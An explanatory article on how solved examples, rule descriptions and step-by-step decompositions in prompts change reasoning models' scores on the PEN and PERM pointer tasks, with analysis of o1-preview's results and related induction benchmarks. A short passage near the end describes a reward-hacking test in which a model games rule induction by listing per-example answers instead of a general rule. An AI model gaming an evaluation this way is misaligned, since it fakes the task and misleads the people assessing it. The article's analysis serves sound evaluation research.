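# How task descriptions and step-by-step decompositions change what reasoning models score on synthetic algorithmic tasks

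## What changes when a prompt gives examples, a description or a decomposition?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Researchers often test such models on synthetic algorithmic tasks, which are artificial puzzles that a program generates and a fixed procedure solves. A model's score depends partly on how much of the procedure the prompt (the text the model receives) reveals. A model may fail almost every instance when the prompt contains only solved examples, solve most of them when the prompt also describes the procedure, and solve still more when the prompt shows the procedure worked through one sub-task at a time. A prompt ablation compares scores on the same task with parts of the prompt added or removed.

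### Chains of thought and examples in the prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text already there. Later steps can therefore use intermediate results that the model has already written down. This written working is called the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates it with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" immediately and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

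Chains of thought began as a way of writing prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples before the new case. In a prompting guide from OpenAI, for example, the zero-shot prompt asks for the keywords of a text, and the few-shot prompt first gives two other texts with their keywords. The examples do not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so any benefit is limited to that response. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include their intermediate steps, and the model then writes out steps for the new case. Researchers soon found that they could drop the examples. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the "think step by step" trick to a paper of May 2022. At this stage, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the steps still had to be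 prompted and varied with the prompt's wording.

Reasoning models learn this habit in training. OpenAI trained o1, introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, was rewarded for correct final answers, according to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026). On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Working step by step also matters for tasks that need no mathematical insight. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running sum. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, whereas R1, its reasoning counterpart, could carry out more than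 100.

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a model-generated summary instead. Apart from that summary, outside researchers could see little more than the prompt, the answer and the response time, so varying the prompt was one of the few ways to find out where in a task such a model went wrong.

The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI advises users of its o-series models to keep instructions brief, leave out "think step by step", and start without examples. This suggests that training already covers what a detailed prompt used to provide, so the prompt might not matter much. If a worked decomposition still raises a reasoning model's score, either the advice does not carry over to unfamiliar procedures or the decomposition helps in some way other than getting the model to reason.

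### Why researchers invent their own tasks

*AlgBench* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks of algorithmic skill draw on textbooks and competitive programming websites. Developers train models on much of the public web, so a model may answer correctly because it remembers the answer, a problem researchers call data contamination. There is evidence of this in *AlgoBench* (2026), where scores across seven models and six prompting strategies were clearly lower on automatically generated variants of published problems than on the originals.

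A program that generates instances avoids the problem because it can produce new inputs, and it can usually compute the right answers too. *SPARK* (2026) takes the answers to its 4,500 generated problems from deterministic solvers, so no human or model has to judge whether a response is good enough. The experimenter can also set the difficulty. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), a single number controls how deep a proof goes or how many variables a problem has. When a simulator can replay the procedure, it can check each step of a solution as well as the final result, as *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes of puzzles.

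Using fresh instances rules out memorised answers, but a model may still have memorised the procedure. The pointer task below and its code have been public since 2024, so the training data of later models may include the rule. If such a model solves the task from examples alone, it may have recognised the rule rather than inferred it from the examples.

### One small instance under three prompts

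The task is Pointer Execution's Neighbour, or PEN. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues introduced it in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. The input is a row of short nonsense words. A small instance from the paper looks like this:

`ab xy nb3ac xy2wv fq0zz xy5wv ab4fq wv7ql rt8gt ry4up ac3rt wv5ql`

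The solver starts at the leftmost word and writes down its right neighbour. It then takes the last two letters of the current word, jumps to the other word that begins with those letters, and writes down that word's right neighbour. It stops when no word matches.

| Current word | Neighbour written down | Letters to match | Next current word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | xy | ab | ab4fq |
| ab4fq | wv7ql | fq | fq0zz |
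| fq0zz | xy5wv | zz | none, so stop |

The answer is "xy wv7ql xy5wv". It contains only the neighbours of the words the solver jumped between, not the words themselves, which makes the task harder than it looks. To continue from the last word of a partial answer, a solver has to step left to recover the current word, jump to its match, and step right again. From "xy", the solver steps left to "ab", jumps to "ab4fq", and steps right to "wv7ql".

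The designers also planted false trails. The neighbours match one another, so "xy" could lead directly to "xy2wv" or to "xy5wv". The unused words also form a chain, from "nb3ac" to "ac3rt" to "rt8gt", so a solver cannot find the right words by checking which ones link up. The researchers gave models much longer instances. One example has 62 words and an answer of 14.

We can describe what a prompt leaves the model to do in terms of three abilities: rule induction, planning and execution. Rule induction is working out the general procedure from examples. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out.

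**Examples only.** An examples-only prompt shows inputs with their answers, then a new input. The model must supply all three abilities itself. If the small instance is one of the examples, its answer fits the pointer rule, but it also fits "write the second, eighth and sixth words". It even fits "write the second word, follow the chain that starts there, and write the rest of that chain backwards", because "xy" leads to "xy5wv" and "xy5wv" to "wv7ql". More examples rule out such alternatives, and the researchers supplied eight. But no number of examples can confirm the idea of an unwritten current word until the model has come up with it.

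**Description.** A description prompt states the rule in a few sentences and usually keeps the examples. In their version, Thomm and colleagues warn twice that the current word is not the neighbour. The model no longer has to infer the rule, but it still has to do some planning, because the rule doesn't specify how to lay out the working. It could alternate between noting each word in the chain and writing its neighbour ("ab", "xy", "ab4fq", "wv7ql"). Or it could list the whole chain first ("ab", "ab4fq", "fq0zz") and look up the neighbours afterwards. Alternating leaves a neighbour as the latest word written, which makes it easier to go wrongly from "xy" to "xy5wv" instead of to "ab4fq".

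Layout affects accuracy, but the better layout can differ between models. Thomm and colleagues told two older models without reasoning training which layout to use. GPT-4 got 23 per cent of its moves right when alternating and 14 per cent when listing the chain first. Gemini-Pro did better with the chain first, getting 33 per cent right against 12 per cent when alternating. Neither model fully solved any instance under either layout.

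**Decomposition.** A decomposition prompt adds the working to the solved examples. If the small instance were one of them, the prompt would show that "ab" leads to "ab4fq", that "ab4fq" leads to "fq0zz" and that nothing begins with "zz". Then it would give the right neighbour of each of the three words and assemble the answer. The model can copy this pattern for a new input, so its remaining task is mostly to carry out the steps. It has to find the word that begins with given letters in a long row, copy it without error, keep its place, and notice when there is no match. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning Algorithmic Compositions* (Thomm, Terzic and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the PEN study, describes what is left as "reliable execution only".

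A decomposition prompt tests transfer as well as execution, because the worked steps belong to other inputs and the model has to apply them to a new one. Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing pure execution in their running-sum experiment, where they gave the model a plan for the input it had to process, naming each entry to look up.

A more serious caution is that this division describes what the task demands of someone who solves it by the rule, and a model may reach the answer another way. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier study, MIRAGE, in which models often answered new cases correctly without being able to recover the general rule behind them. A correct answer from examples alone is therefore weaker evidence of rule induction than it seems, although PEN's false trails were designed to make shortcuts fail. The prompts also differ in several ways at once. A decomposition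 shows the plan, how long the working should be and what form it should take, and any of these could change the score.

### What counts as a right answer

Task accuracy is the share of instances whose whole answer is correct, so an answer with one wrong word out of 14 counts the same as an answer with all 14 wrong. Thomm and colleagues therefore add two partial measures.

Match accuracy is the share of output steps that follow correctly from the step before, even if that earlier step was wrong. Termination accuracy is the share of answers that stop where the procedure stops. An answer passes this test if, in the input, the word to the left of the answer's last word has no further match. The three measures differ on the small instance as follows, where each move from one output word to the next counts as a step.

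| Answer | Correct moves | Stops properly | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy wv7ql xy5wv | 2 of 2 | yes | yes |
| xy wv7ql | 1 of 1 | no | no |
| xy xy2wv wv5ql ry4up | 2 of 3 | yes | no |
| xy xy5wv wv7ql | 0 of 2 | no | no |

The answer "xy wv7ql" contains no wrong move but ends too early, since "ab4fq" still points to "fq0zz". In "xy xy2wv wv5ql ry4up", the solver made one wrong move at the start and then followed the unused chain correctly to its end, so the answer passes the termination test even though only its first word is right. The answer "xy xy5wv wv7ql" comes from matching the neighbours to each other and has all the right words in the wrong order. Task accuracy alone does not distinguish these three failures.

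The gap between accuracy per move and accuracy on whole answers widens as answers get longer. If each move succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *t* moves in a run succeed with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. An answer of 14 words takes 13 moves after the first word. At 95 per cent accuracy per move, about 51 per cent of such answers are entirely correct, and at 99 per cent, about 88 per cent are. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula as an illustration, then show that real models depart from it because accuracy per step tends to fall as a task goes on. Even under this simple formula, a model that understands the procedure can have low task accuracy, and a small improvement in execution can look like a large improvement in ability.

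Run completion is separate from termination. It records whether the model finishes reasoning and gives an answer within its time or token limit. For example, a run on the small instance might correctly find "ab", "ab4fq" and "fq0zz", search the row again for something beginning with "zz", and reach the limit before it writes an answer line, leaving nothing to score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats stopped output with no extractable answer as an invalid answer, so it counts as a failure in task accuracy. By contrast, a run that answers "xy wv7ql" is complete but has a termination error.

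Solution time is the number of seconds from sending the prompt to receiving the answer. Two runs that both return "xy wv7ql xy5wv" get the same score on any accuracy measure, even if one takes 20 seconds and the other takes 80. A faster answer isn't necessarily correct, since a run that stops early at "xy wv7ql" could easily be the quickest of all. Solution time also depends on the provider's machines, so many researchers instead count reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, distinguishes these from the tokens of the prompt and of the visible answer.

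### The question behind the scores

Thomm and colleagues tested o1-preview, the early release of o1, on PEN. Its task accuracy was 0 per cent with examples only, 70 per cent with a description and a request to reason step by step, and 85 per cent with a decomposition.

A description or decomposition in the prompt might reveal an ability the model already had. A capability is called latent when the model's weights support it but a given test does not bring it out, and elicitation means bringing it out by changing the prompt or tools, or with some light training. Thomm and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the models learned the necessary operations in training and the prompt determines whether they use them. But a decomposition prompt also contains an algorithm that a person designed. Thomm and colleagues concede that a model that succeeds with the worked prompt for PEN's sister task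 is executing a hand-crafted procedure, so part of the competence comes from the prompt. Hariri and colleagues would not attribute the score to the model or the prompt alone, because they treat the whole system of model, prompt, budget and stopping rule as the object under evaluation.

"The ability to do PEN" may also be several abilities. A model could be poor at inducing the rule, adequate at planning and excellent at execution, and its score would then depend as much on which of these the prompt required as on the model. When a change of prompt raises the score, it is hard to tell which of these explanations is correct, and therefore what we have learned about the model.

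## What happened when o1-preview was given all three prompts?

The o1-preview scores were a late addition to a paper in which Thomm and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a language model that has learned several small skills can combine them without much further practice. They trained small models using Meta's LLaMA design from scratch on the parts of PEN: copying a row of words, copying it backwards, and following a chain of matches. A model with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) needed 20,000 to 60,000 examples to master each part. When the same training run also included 100,000 examples of PEN itself, the model solved none of the test cases. It reached 93 per cent with 500,000 examples and 97 per cent with a million.

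A smaller model, with 28 million parameters, learned PEN from 300,000 examples, while the larger model scored zero with the same number. The researchers had trained the smaller model to predict the current word as well as the answer. A solver has to keep track of this word but never writes it down, and training the model to predict it made PEN much easier to learn. The prompting experiments try something similar on models that are already trained.

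In the February 2024 version of their paper, Thomm and colleagues prompted only GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. For the final version, published in December 2024, they also tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in the meantime. They ran it on PEN and a related task, with three prompts for each.

### Decoys in PEN

The easiest mistake in PEN is to match the neighbour instead of the current word, and Thomm and colleagues built the rows so that this mistake appears to work. In the small instance with the answer "xy wv7ql xy5wv", the neighbour "xy" matches both "xy5wv" and "xy2wv". The word "xy5wv" belongs in the answer, but not at that point. The word "xy2wv" is a decoy that differs from it only in the digit and stands next to a word outside the true chain.

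All but one of the neighbours in a PEN answer lead to one real word and one decoy in this way. Because of the decoys, a solver that matches neighbours can pick up words that don't belong in the answer, whereas without them it would only put the right words in the wrong order.

To measure the decoys' effect, the researchers removed them and gave the two older models worked examples. GPT-4's share of correct moves (its match accuracy) rose from 23 to 39 per cent, while Gemini-Pro's fell from 12 to 8 per cent. Neither model solved any instances, so the decoys explain some of GPT-4's wrong moves but not its failure to solve the task.

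### Counting in PERM

The sister task, Pointer Execution Reverse Multicount (PERM), has no neighbours or decoys. The solver gets a row of words and a start word, follows the chain of matches to its end, and writes the chain out in reverse. The solver also gives each word a number, which is how many matches it took to reach the word multiplied by how many of those matches went left.

In a short case from the paper, the row has 20 words and the start word is "sr0mw".

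| Word in the chain | Place in the row | Matches so far | Leftward matches so far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sr0mw | 5th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mw0oq | 8th | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oq0zt | 7th | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No word begins with "zt", so the chain ends there and the answer is "oq0zt.2 mw0oq.0 sr0mw.0".

Because the answer is reversed, a solver must find the end of the chain before it can write the first word. The counting makes mistakes spread, because one misjudged direction changes the number on every later word in the chain. In another of the paper's examples, a chain of 13 words ends with "tx0tg", which gets the number 60 from twelve matches, five of them leftward. A solver that overlooked the first leftward match would get nine of the 13 numbers wrong.

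PERM is also hard to infer from examples. The numbers 2, 0 and 0 in the short example fit both the real rule and "twice the number of leftward matches". The longer example rules out the second rule, provided the solver thinks of multiplying two counts.

### GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro

Thomm and colleagues first tested GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro with a series of prompts that gave progressively more help. Every prompt contained eight solved examples. The series ends with two alternative kinds of worked solution. One follows the layout that GPT-4 tended to choose by itself, and the other splits the task into sub-tasks. The table gives task accuracy.

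| Prompt | GPT-4, PEN | Gemini-Pro, PEN | GPT-4, PERM | Gemini-Pro, PERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| With a description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| With a description and a request to reason step by step | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| The same, with solutions worked in GPT-4's usual layout | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| The same, with solutions worked by sub-task | 0% | 0% | 42% | 9% |

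Scores on PEN stayed at zero throughout. They were also zero when the researchers asked the models to recall similar problems before starting or raised the number of examples from eight to 32.

On PERM, with solutions worked in the usual layout, GPT-4 got 96 per cent of its matches right but fully solved only 14 per cent of the instances. It could follow the chain but got the numbers wrong. Thomm and colleagues noticed that it tried to judge whether a match lay to the left without first working out the words' positions, and was often wrong. Their sub-task solutions therefore first number every word in the row, so that the model only has to compare two numbers. For example, a match from the 12th word to the 10th goes left. Task accuracy tripled, although match accuracy hardly changed. The helpful part of this decomposition was a fix for one weak operation, which the researchers could design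 only because they had seen where GPT-4 struggled.

GPT-4's wrong answers consisted almost entirely of words from the input. In the February version, Thomm and colleagues reported that the share of invented words was 5 per cent or less for GPT-4 and up to 40 per cent for Gemini-Pro. So GPT-4 could read and copy the words, but it chose the wrong ones.

#### Tokens and nonsense words

GPT-4 might have failed because of how its input is split into tokens, the units of text a model receives, rather than how it reasons. If the tokeniser splits the pair "bq" into "b" and "q", matching that pair takes more work. Thomm and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokeniser always separated the beginning, the digit and the end of a word, as the task requires, but split 13.2 per cent of the letter pairs.

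The researchers then removed those pairs and reran GPT-4 on PEN by having it write code, its best method for the task. Accuracy fell from 19 to 5 per cent. Removing the pairs should have made the task slightly easier, if it had any effect, so the fall may just be noise from a small sample. There is no sign that the split pairs had been lowering GPT-4's accuracy.

They also built Natural-PEN, which replaces the letter pairs with three-letter English words from a Scrabble list, limited to the 707 that are single tokens for GPT-4. GPT-4 still solved none of the tasks with worked examples and 5 per cent with code, so unfamiliar nonsense words were not the main obstacle either.

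These controls cover only GPT-4. The researchers could not find an open tokeniser for Gemini-Pro, and they report no such controls for o1-preview. Their absence matters less for o1-preview, because it solves most instances and so can evidently read the words.

#### Letting GPT-4 write code

A model that understands the rule should be able to write a program that applies it to a long row without positional errors. The researchers gave GPT-4 the description, one solved example and a code interpreter, which let it write, run and revise programs over several rounds. It solved 19 per cent of PEN instances and 13 per cent of PERM instances.

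They then read 20 of GPT-4's attempts, chosen at random. The model copied the input correctly every time, and its code always ran. Ten per cent of the attempts gave the right answer, 65 per cent gave a wrong one, and in about a quarter the model used up its ten tries. In 35 per cent of cases, its first program went into an infinite loop. It never tested its program on the solved example in the prompt, which would have exposed many of these errors.

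In the code runs, the computer did the matching, so the wrong answers came from programs that encoded the wrong procedure. This shows that, besides being weak at execution, GPT-4 could not reliably turn the description of the rule into a correct plan.

### The results for o1-preview

Thomm and colleagues tested o1-preview with three prompts. The first contained only examples, the second added a task description and a request to reason step by step, and the third also included solutions worked by sub-task. For PEN, these solutions use the chain-first layout.

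| Task | Prompt | Task accuracy | Match accuracy | Termination accuracy | Average solution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEN | Examples only | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 83 s |
| PEN | Description | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 77 s |
| PEN | Decomposition | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 41 s |
| PERM | Examples only | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 86 s |
| PERM | Description | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 64 s |
| PERM | Decomposition | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 47 s |

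With examples only, o1-preview did hardly better than GPT-4. Both scored zero on PEN, and on PERM o1-preview scored 10 per cent and GPT-4 scored 6. o1-preview's training in reasoning had not enabled it to work out these rules from eight examples. It took longest on the prompts with the least information, so it did not give up early. The examples contain enough information, at least for a solver that has the basic operations. A simple search program found PEN's rule from a single example when the researchers supplied it with those operations.

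Even the 10 per cent on PERM is weak evidence that o1-preview had found the rule. If none of the matches in a chain go left, every number in the answer is zero, so a model that had worked out the reversed chain but not the counting could get such an instance right by writing zeros.

The clearest result in the experiment is that the description helped o1-preview a great deal and GPT-4 hardly at all. On PEN, o1-preview's score rose from 0 to 70 per cent with the description, while GPT-4 stayed at 0 with the same kind of prompt. A description helps only a model that can turn it into a plan and carry out that plan over a dozen or so moves, which o1-preview usually could do.

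The decomposition added another 15 points on PEN and 19 on PERM. Thomm and colleagues conclude that their hand-crafted solutions work better than the ones o1-preview finds on its own. The decomposition also cut the solution time on PEN from 77 seconds to 41, whereas the description had saved only six seconds. One possible explanation is that o1-preview spent much of its time working out how to organise the search, and no longer had to once the prompt gave it a layout to copy. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning, so the researchers could not check whether it followed their layout.

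### Errors that come in clusters

The partial scores contain more information about the failures than the paper draws out. Take PEN with a description, where 86 per cent of moves were correct. The eight PEN answers printed in the paper have between 11 and 16 words, with an average of 13, so a typical answer takes about 12 moves after its first word. If each move went wrong independently of the others, the share of answers with every move right would be

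0.86<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.16.

The actual task accuracy was 0.70. If errors were independent, about 97 per cent of moves would have to be correct to reach that figure. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of answers.

We can also estimate how bad the failed answers were. A fully correct answer has a match accuracy of 1, so if every answer carries equal weight in the average, the 70 per cent that were correct contribute 0.70 to the overall 0.86. The 30 per cent that failed contribute the remaining 0.16, so their average match accuracy is 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.53, which means that nearly half of the moves in a failed answer were wrong on average.

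That is more than an occasional slip would cause. Under match accuracy, whether a move counts as correct depends only on the word before it, so a solver that jumps to the wrong word once and then carries on correctly loses one move in 12 and still scores 0.92. A solver that loses half the moves has made repeated mistakes, most likely by following a wrong rule for a while.

Matching the neighbours to each other is one such wrong rule. The description could lead to another, because it doesn't specify which "neighbor" of the current word to output. The leftmost word has only a right neighbour, but later words have one on each side. On the small instance, a solver who took the left neighbour wherever there was one would answer "xy xy5wv xy2wv", with no correct moves. The solved examples rule out this reading, but the model has to check it against them.

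At least some of the failures look like misunderstandings of the procedure rather than careless execution of it, but an average of 0.53 does not prove that all of them were. The average would be about the same if four in ten failed answers had every move wrong and the others contained a single slip. Some rows may also be harder than others.

The decomposition prompt is consistent with this. Its worked solutions always use the term "right neighbor" and keep the chain separate from the neighbours, and match accuracy rose to 1.00 with this prompt. So the decomposition may have helped partly by clarifying an ambiguity in the description, which a better description could also have done.

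### An answer with no wrong moves that is still wrong

All of o1-preview's moves on PEN were correct, but its task accuracy was only 85 per cent. Stopping in the wrong place explains very little of the gap, because 98 per cent of answers stopped properly. About 13 per cent of answers had correct moves and ended in the right place but were still wrong.

A wrong or missing first word would have this effect. Match accuracy covers the moves between output words, so it does not test whether the answer began in the right place. On the small instance, the only move in "wv7ql xy5wv" is correct and the answer stops properly, so it is wrong only because it lacks "xy". This mistake would be easy to make because the chain starts with a bare two-letter word, "ab", followed by the full word "ab4fq". A solver might treat "ab" as a label for the starting point and forget that it has a neighbour too.

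The scoring could also be responsible. Thomm and colleagues do not explain how they treated runs that gave no readable answer. Counting these as failures in task accuracy but leaving them out of the partial scores would produce the results in the table. Formatting could also matter, since the worked solutions put the final answer in quotation marks and the plain examples do not. A strict comparison might reject a correct answer for its punctuation. The paper prints none of o1-preview's answers, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. A missing first word would be a real error, but if formatting was the problem, the true accuracy would be above 85 per cent.

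On PERM, the decomposition raised task accuracy from 0.71 to 0.90, while match accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.90, a drop small enough to be chance. The match score for PERM seems to ignore the numbers attached to the words, since GPT-4 could score 96 per cent on it while getting most of the counting wrong. By the same subtraction as before, o1-preview's failed answers with the description still had about 79 per cent of their matches right. On that reading of the score, many of them probably contained a good chain with bad numbers or a bad ending. With the decomposition, the failed answers had almost no matches right, which suggests that the worked solutions had removed most of the near misses, leaving complete failures such as an answer in the wrong order or no usable answer at all.

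### Several things changed at once

Thomm and colleagues added the task description and the request to reason step by step together, so comparing the examples-only prompt with the description prompt does not isolate the effect of the description. They separated the two for GPT-4, and on PERM the request had the bigger effect. The description raised match accuracy from 37 to 45 per cent, and the request then raised it to 74 per cent.

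For o1-preview, the request to reason probably did much less. The model spent 83 seconds on the examples-only prompt, which suggests that it reasons at length whether or not it is asked to. A general instruction to reason also seems unlikely to reveal the rule. The description therefore very likely accounts for most of the 70 points on PEN, but the experiment did not measure this, and the estimate rests on a judgement about how reasoning models work.

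All three prompts included examples, so it is unknown how well o1-preview would do with a description alone. It might do just as well, or it might need the examples to work out what "neighbor" means. It is also unknown how well it would do with the decomposition but no description, because every prompt with the decomposition also included the description. Each task was presented in only one layout. GPT-4 had done worse on PEN with the chain-first layout than with its usual one, but nobody tested whether the layout affected o1-preview's performance.

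### How many instances were there?

The paper does not give the number of test instances behind these scores, and it reports no error bars. In the mandatory conference checklist, the researchers explain that repeated runs seemed irrelevant to their main claims, which concern broad trends in how much data models need. That is reasonable for a paper about training LLaMA models, but the missing information makes it hard to tell whether 85 per cent is really better than 70.

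A termination accuracy of 0.98 implies at least 40 scored answers, because one failure among 39 would round to 0.97. If each prompt was scored on exactly 40 instances, with different instances for each prompt, the 15-point gain from the decomposition on PEN would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 18 points either way, and could be luck. With 100 instances per prompt, the margin would shrink to about 11 points, and the gain would be fairly secure.

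The gain from the decomposition also appeared on PERM. If both tasks had only 40 instances per prompt, the average gain would be 17 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The decomposition therefore probably helped o1-preview, although its effect could be anywhere from slight to large. The description clearly had an effect, because a rise from 0 to 70 per cent is far too big to be chance, even with 40 instances.

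### One model, tested once

These figures describe one early reasoning model from 2024. No one appears to have published the same three-prompt comparison for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Later researchers have cited the paper but not repeated the comparison; *Compositional-ARC* (2025), for example, tests abstract spatial reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether current reasoning models still need a description to solve PEN, or whether a decomposition would still make them more accurate.

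## Why does a description do what more examples do not?

On PEN, o1-preview solved no instances with eight examples, but 70 per cent once the prompt also described the rule. Eight examples may contain too little information to determine the rule, or they may contain enough and the model could not find it. More examples should eventually work as well as a description in the first case, but may do very little in the second. The evidence mostly favours the second explanation, although a shortage of information also matters when there are only one or two examples.

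### Rule induction as a search

We can think of rule induction as a search through candidate procedures. The solver tries candidates on the examples until it finds one that gives all the right answers. The search is harder when there are more candidates, and harder still when the right one is not among the first the solver would try.

Thomm and colleagues wrote a small program that carries out this search for PEN. It builds its procedure from eight actions: fetching the last word it wrote, stepping left, stepping right, jumping to the matching word, writing down the current word, fetching an end marker, checking whether the answer has only just begun, and checking whether the last operation failed. The outcomes of its last two actions determine the next one. There are 11 possible outcomes, which make 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. Learning the task means choosing one of the eight actions for each pair,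 so there are 8<sup>121</sup>, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>109</sup>, possible procedures.

The program cannot try every combination of choices, so it uses hill climbing. It changes its choices bit by bit, favours changes that get more words of the example's answer right, and restarts when it gets stuck. It learned PEN perfectly from one example. The core of the procedure has only five steps: fetch the last word written, step left, jump to the match, step right, and write. Only about a dozen of the 121 choices affect the result, because the pairs of outcomes covered by the others never come up. The search is therefore far smaller than the total number of combinations suggests.

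A single example is therefore enough for a solver with the right building blocks, but the people who chose those blocks already knew the rule. For a language model, the rule could also involve alphabetical order, letter counts, arithmetic on the digits, or anything else that people do with rows of words.

The program also had an advantage in checking candidates, because it ran each one mechanically, whereas a language model without a code tool has to carry out the steps itself. At 95 per cent accuracy per move, a solver applying the right rule would reproduce a 14-word answer only about half the time. It might then reject the right rule because of its own mistake, which can make poor execution look like poor induction.

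Giving the older models more examples did not help them find the rule. Thomm and colleagues raised the number from eight to 32 for GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, but could not test 64 because the prompt did not fit in GPT-4's context window. Most partial scores rose. GPT-4's match accuracy on PERM went from 37 to 59 per cent, and Gemini-Pro's on PEN went from 3 to 20. But with 32 examples neither model solved any instance of either task, although both had solved a few PERM instances with eight. The researchers did not repeat this test with o1-preview, so we don't know whether a reasoning model would have used the extra examples better.

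### When the examples fit several rules

A model can find a rule that fits every example and still get the next answer wrong, because another rule fits them too. *Beyond Prediction* points out that tests of induction seldom check for this.

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it happens by taking sums from a collection of school maths problems and changing the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. One change is to reverse the digits of the numbers, do the sum, and reverse the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. Other changes add a hidden constant to every result or swap the meanings of the plus and times signs.

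When a model's answer was wrong, the researchers had another language model turn its explanation into a program, which they ran on all the examples in the prompt. If the program reproduced both the examples and the model's own answer, they counted the answer as right. With one example, this correction raised GPT-5's score by as much as 59 points. With about eight examples, most of the ambiguity was gone, and with 16 or more, the correction made almost no difference.

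Ambiguity is thus a serious problem when there is only one example and a minor one when there are eight, at least for rules this simple. PEN's rule is more complicated, but each PEN example also gives more evidence about the rule, because its answer takes about a dozen moves.

A "rule" that merely lists the examples will fit them, however many there are. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes a test in which a model should conclude that plants with purple leaves are toxic, but might instead write that plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe, and so on. To catch this, the testers rename the plants and check the answer again, since only a real rule still works with the new names.

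### A test with guaranteed examples

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) ruled out ambiguity in advance. Its tasks change one string of letters into another. A typical rule is that "a" becomes "b" when it follows a "b", which turns "ba" into "bb". In the simplest family, each change depends on a fixed number of neighbouring input letters, called the window. For this family, there is a known set of examples that only one function fits. With two letters and a window of two, the set has six strings: "a", "b", "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", each with its output.

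The prompt also named the family of functions, the window size and the alphabet, which narrows the search considerably. With four letters, a window of four and three rules to find, there are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possible places for a rule, and 2,763,520 ways to choose three of them. At this setting, in the simplest family, the reasoning model o3-mini found 73 per cent of the individual rules, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini's complete set of rules reproduced all the examples for only one function, and GPT-4o's for none. The researchers tested ten functions per setting, which is too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

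When Hua and colleagues added new examples to the sufficient set, the models found rules that fitted all the examples for far fewer functions, and for almost none when the set was four or five times the minimum size. Repeating the old examples to make the prompt equally long lowered the scores much less. Any function of the permitted kind that fits the minimum set also fits the added examples, so they did not make the test stricter. In the simplest family, however, the added strings have to be longer than the window, so several rules may act on the same string, which makes it harder to see which rule caused which change.

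Overall, o3-mini's rules reproduced all the examples for 5.7 per cent of functions in the benchmark's main ranking, which gives most weight to the hardest settings, and for 34 per cent in a ranking with more even weights. That was the best result in the March 2025 paper. These scores come from early reasoning models, and later ones have done much better at other induction tests. The experiment still shows that a capable model can fail to find a rule even when the examples are logically sufficient to identify it.

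### The same models with the rule or with examples

*MatheMagic* allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers gave the same models either the rule without examples or examples without the rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, of which only GPT-5 is a reasoning model.

| Model | Rule, no examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
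| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |

Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20 per cent of the questions by coincidence, so that is the baseline. The two models without reasoning scored higher with one or two sentences stating the rule than with 512 examples. GPT-5 needed about 64 examples to match its score with the rule, and with 512 it scored slightly higher. A description therefore isn't always better. A strong reasoning model can work out simple rules from examples, and examples may also resolve details that the description leaves open.

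Adding a description of the rule to the examples helps more for some rules than others, because a description does little for a model that struggles to carry out the procedure. Qwen2.5 72B answered 85 per cent of the digit-reversal questions correctly when the prompt contained both the rule and 512 examples, and 25 per cent with the examples alone. When the altered arithmetic required the answer in an unfamiliar number base, the model answered only 44 per cent correctly with the rule and 36 per cent without it.

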